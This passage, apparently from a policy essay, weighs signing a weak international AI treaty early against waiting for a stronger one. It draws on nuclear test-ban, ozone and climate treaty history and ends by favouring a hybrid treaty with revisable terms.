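w > (q − r) × S

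If w is 10 and S is 100, signing early is worthwhile unless it cuts the chance of a strong treaty by more than ten percentage points, for example from 40 per cent to below 30 per cent. If signing early raises that chance, there is no reason to wait. The formula leaves out timing, but it shows that people who disagree about signing early may really disagree about whether weak treaties lead to strong ones.

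One argument for signing early is that compute would become harder to monitor with delay, since Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to spread and their supply chain to become less concentrated. Even a weak treaty would give evaluators practice and produce records that later negotiators could use. It would also require less trust than a stronger one. The Baruch Plan proposed comprehensive international control of atomic energy in one step and was never adopted, and governments had no treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963.

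Villalobos and Maas consider starting with a framework convention and adding protocols later, as governments did for ozone and the climate. They argue that rival governments may accept only vague duties, and that such a treaty would not stop an ambitious government from doing more. A detailed treaty written in haste could lock in poor rules for decades, because treaties with many parties are hard to amend.

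People who prefer to wait can point out that some governments treat a minimum as all they need to do, as Villalobos and Maas acknowledge. The protocols may also come late. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention did, and the first protocol to the biodiversity convention entered into force ten years after its convention. The Montreal Protocol was the exception, entering into force only four months after the ozone convention.

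Political attention may not last either. Hatz describes research on the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed giving up control of nuclear technology, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. If the summer's AI attacks have created a similar opportunity, leaders could use it up on a weak treaty and claim to have dealt with the problem. On its website, MIRI advises against taking smaller steps first because it considers the situation already out of hand, but its academic draft includes a plan for building up to the full agreement in stages.

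The history of nuclear testing supports both sides. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, partly because governments could not reliably detect them. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout and gave later negotiators a base to build on. It also removed the most visible reason for public anger, and countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Negotiators did not finish the text of a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

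The slow protocols are weaker evidence against framework conventions than they seem. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that governments choose a framework because they are already deadlocked. The same disagreement would have delayed a detailed treaty. Waiting for a detailed treaty therefore makes sense only if something is likely to end the deadlock, such as better verification or another serious incident. Governments can't control when an incident happens or be sure that it won't harm them.

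Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid treaty that sets firm duties and immediate verification where states already agree, and lists protocols to negotiate by set dates. This seems the better choice as long as the weak parts are easy to change. The three states in the example could sign in 2027 if they let a majority revise the compute threshold, set fines as a share of turnover and gave the evaluator clause an expiry date. If State A insisted on a compute threshold of 10^26, a $20 million figure for fines and unanimous consent to any change, State C would have a good reason to wait.
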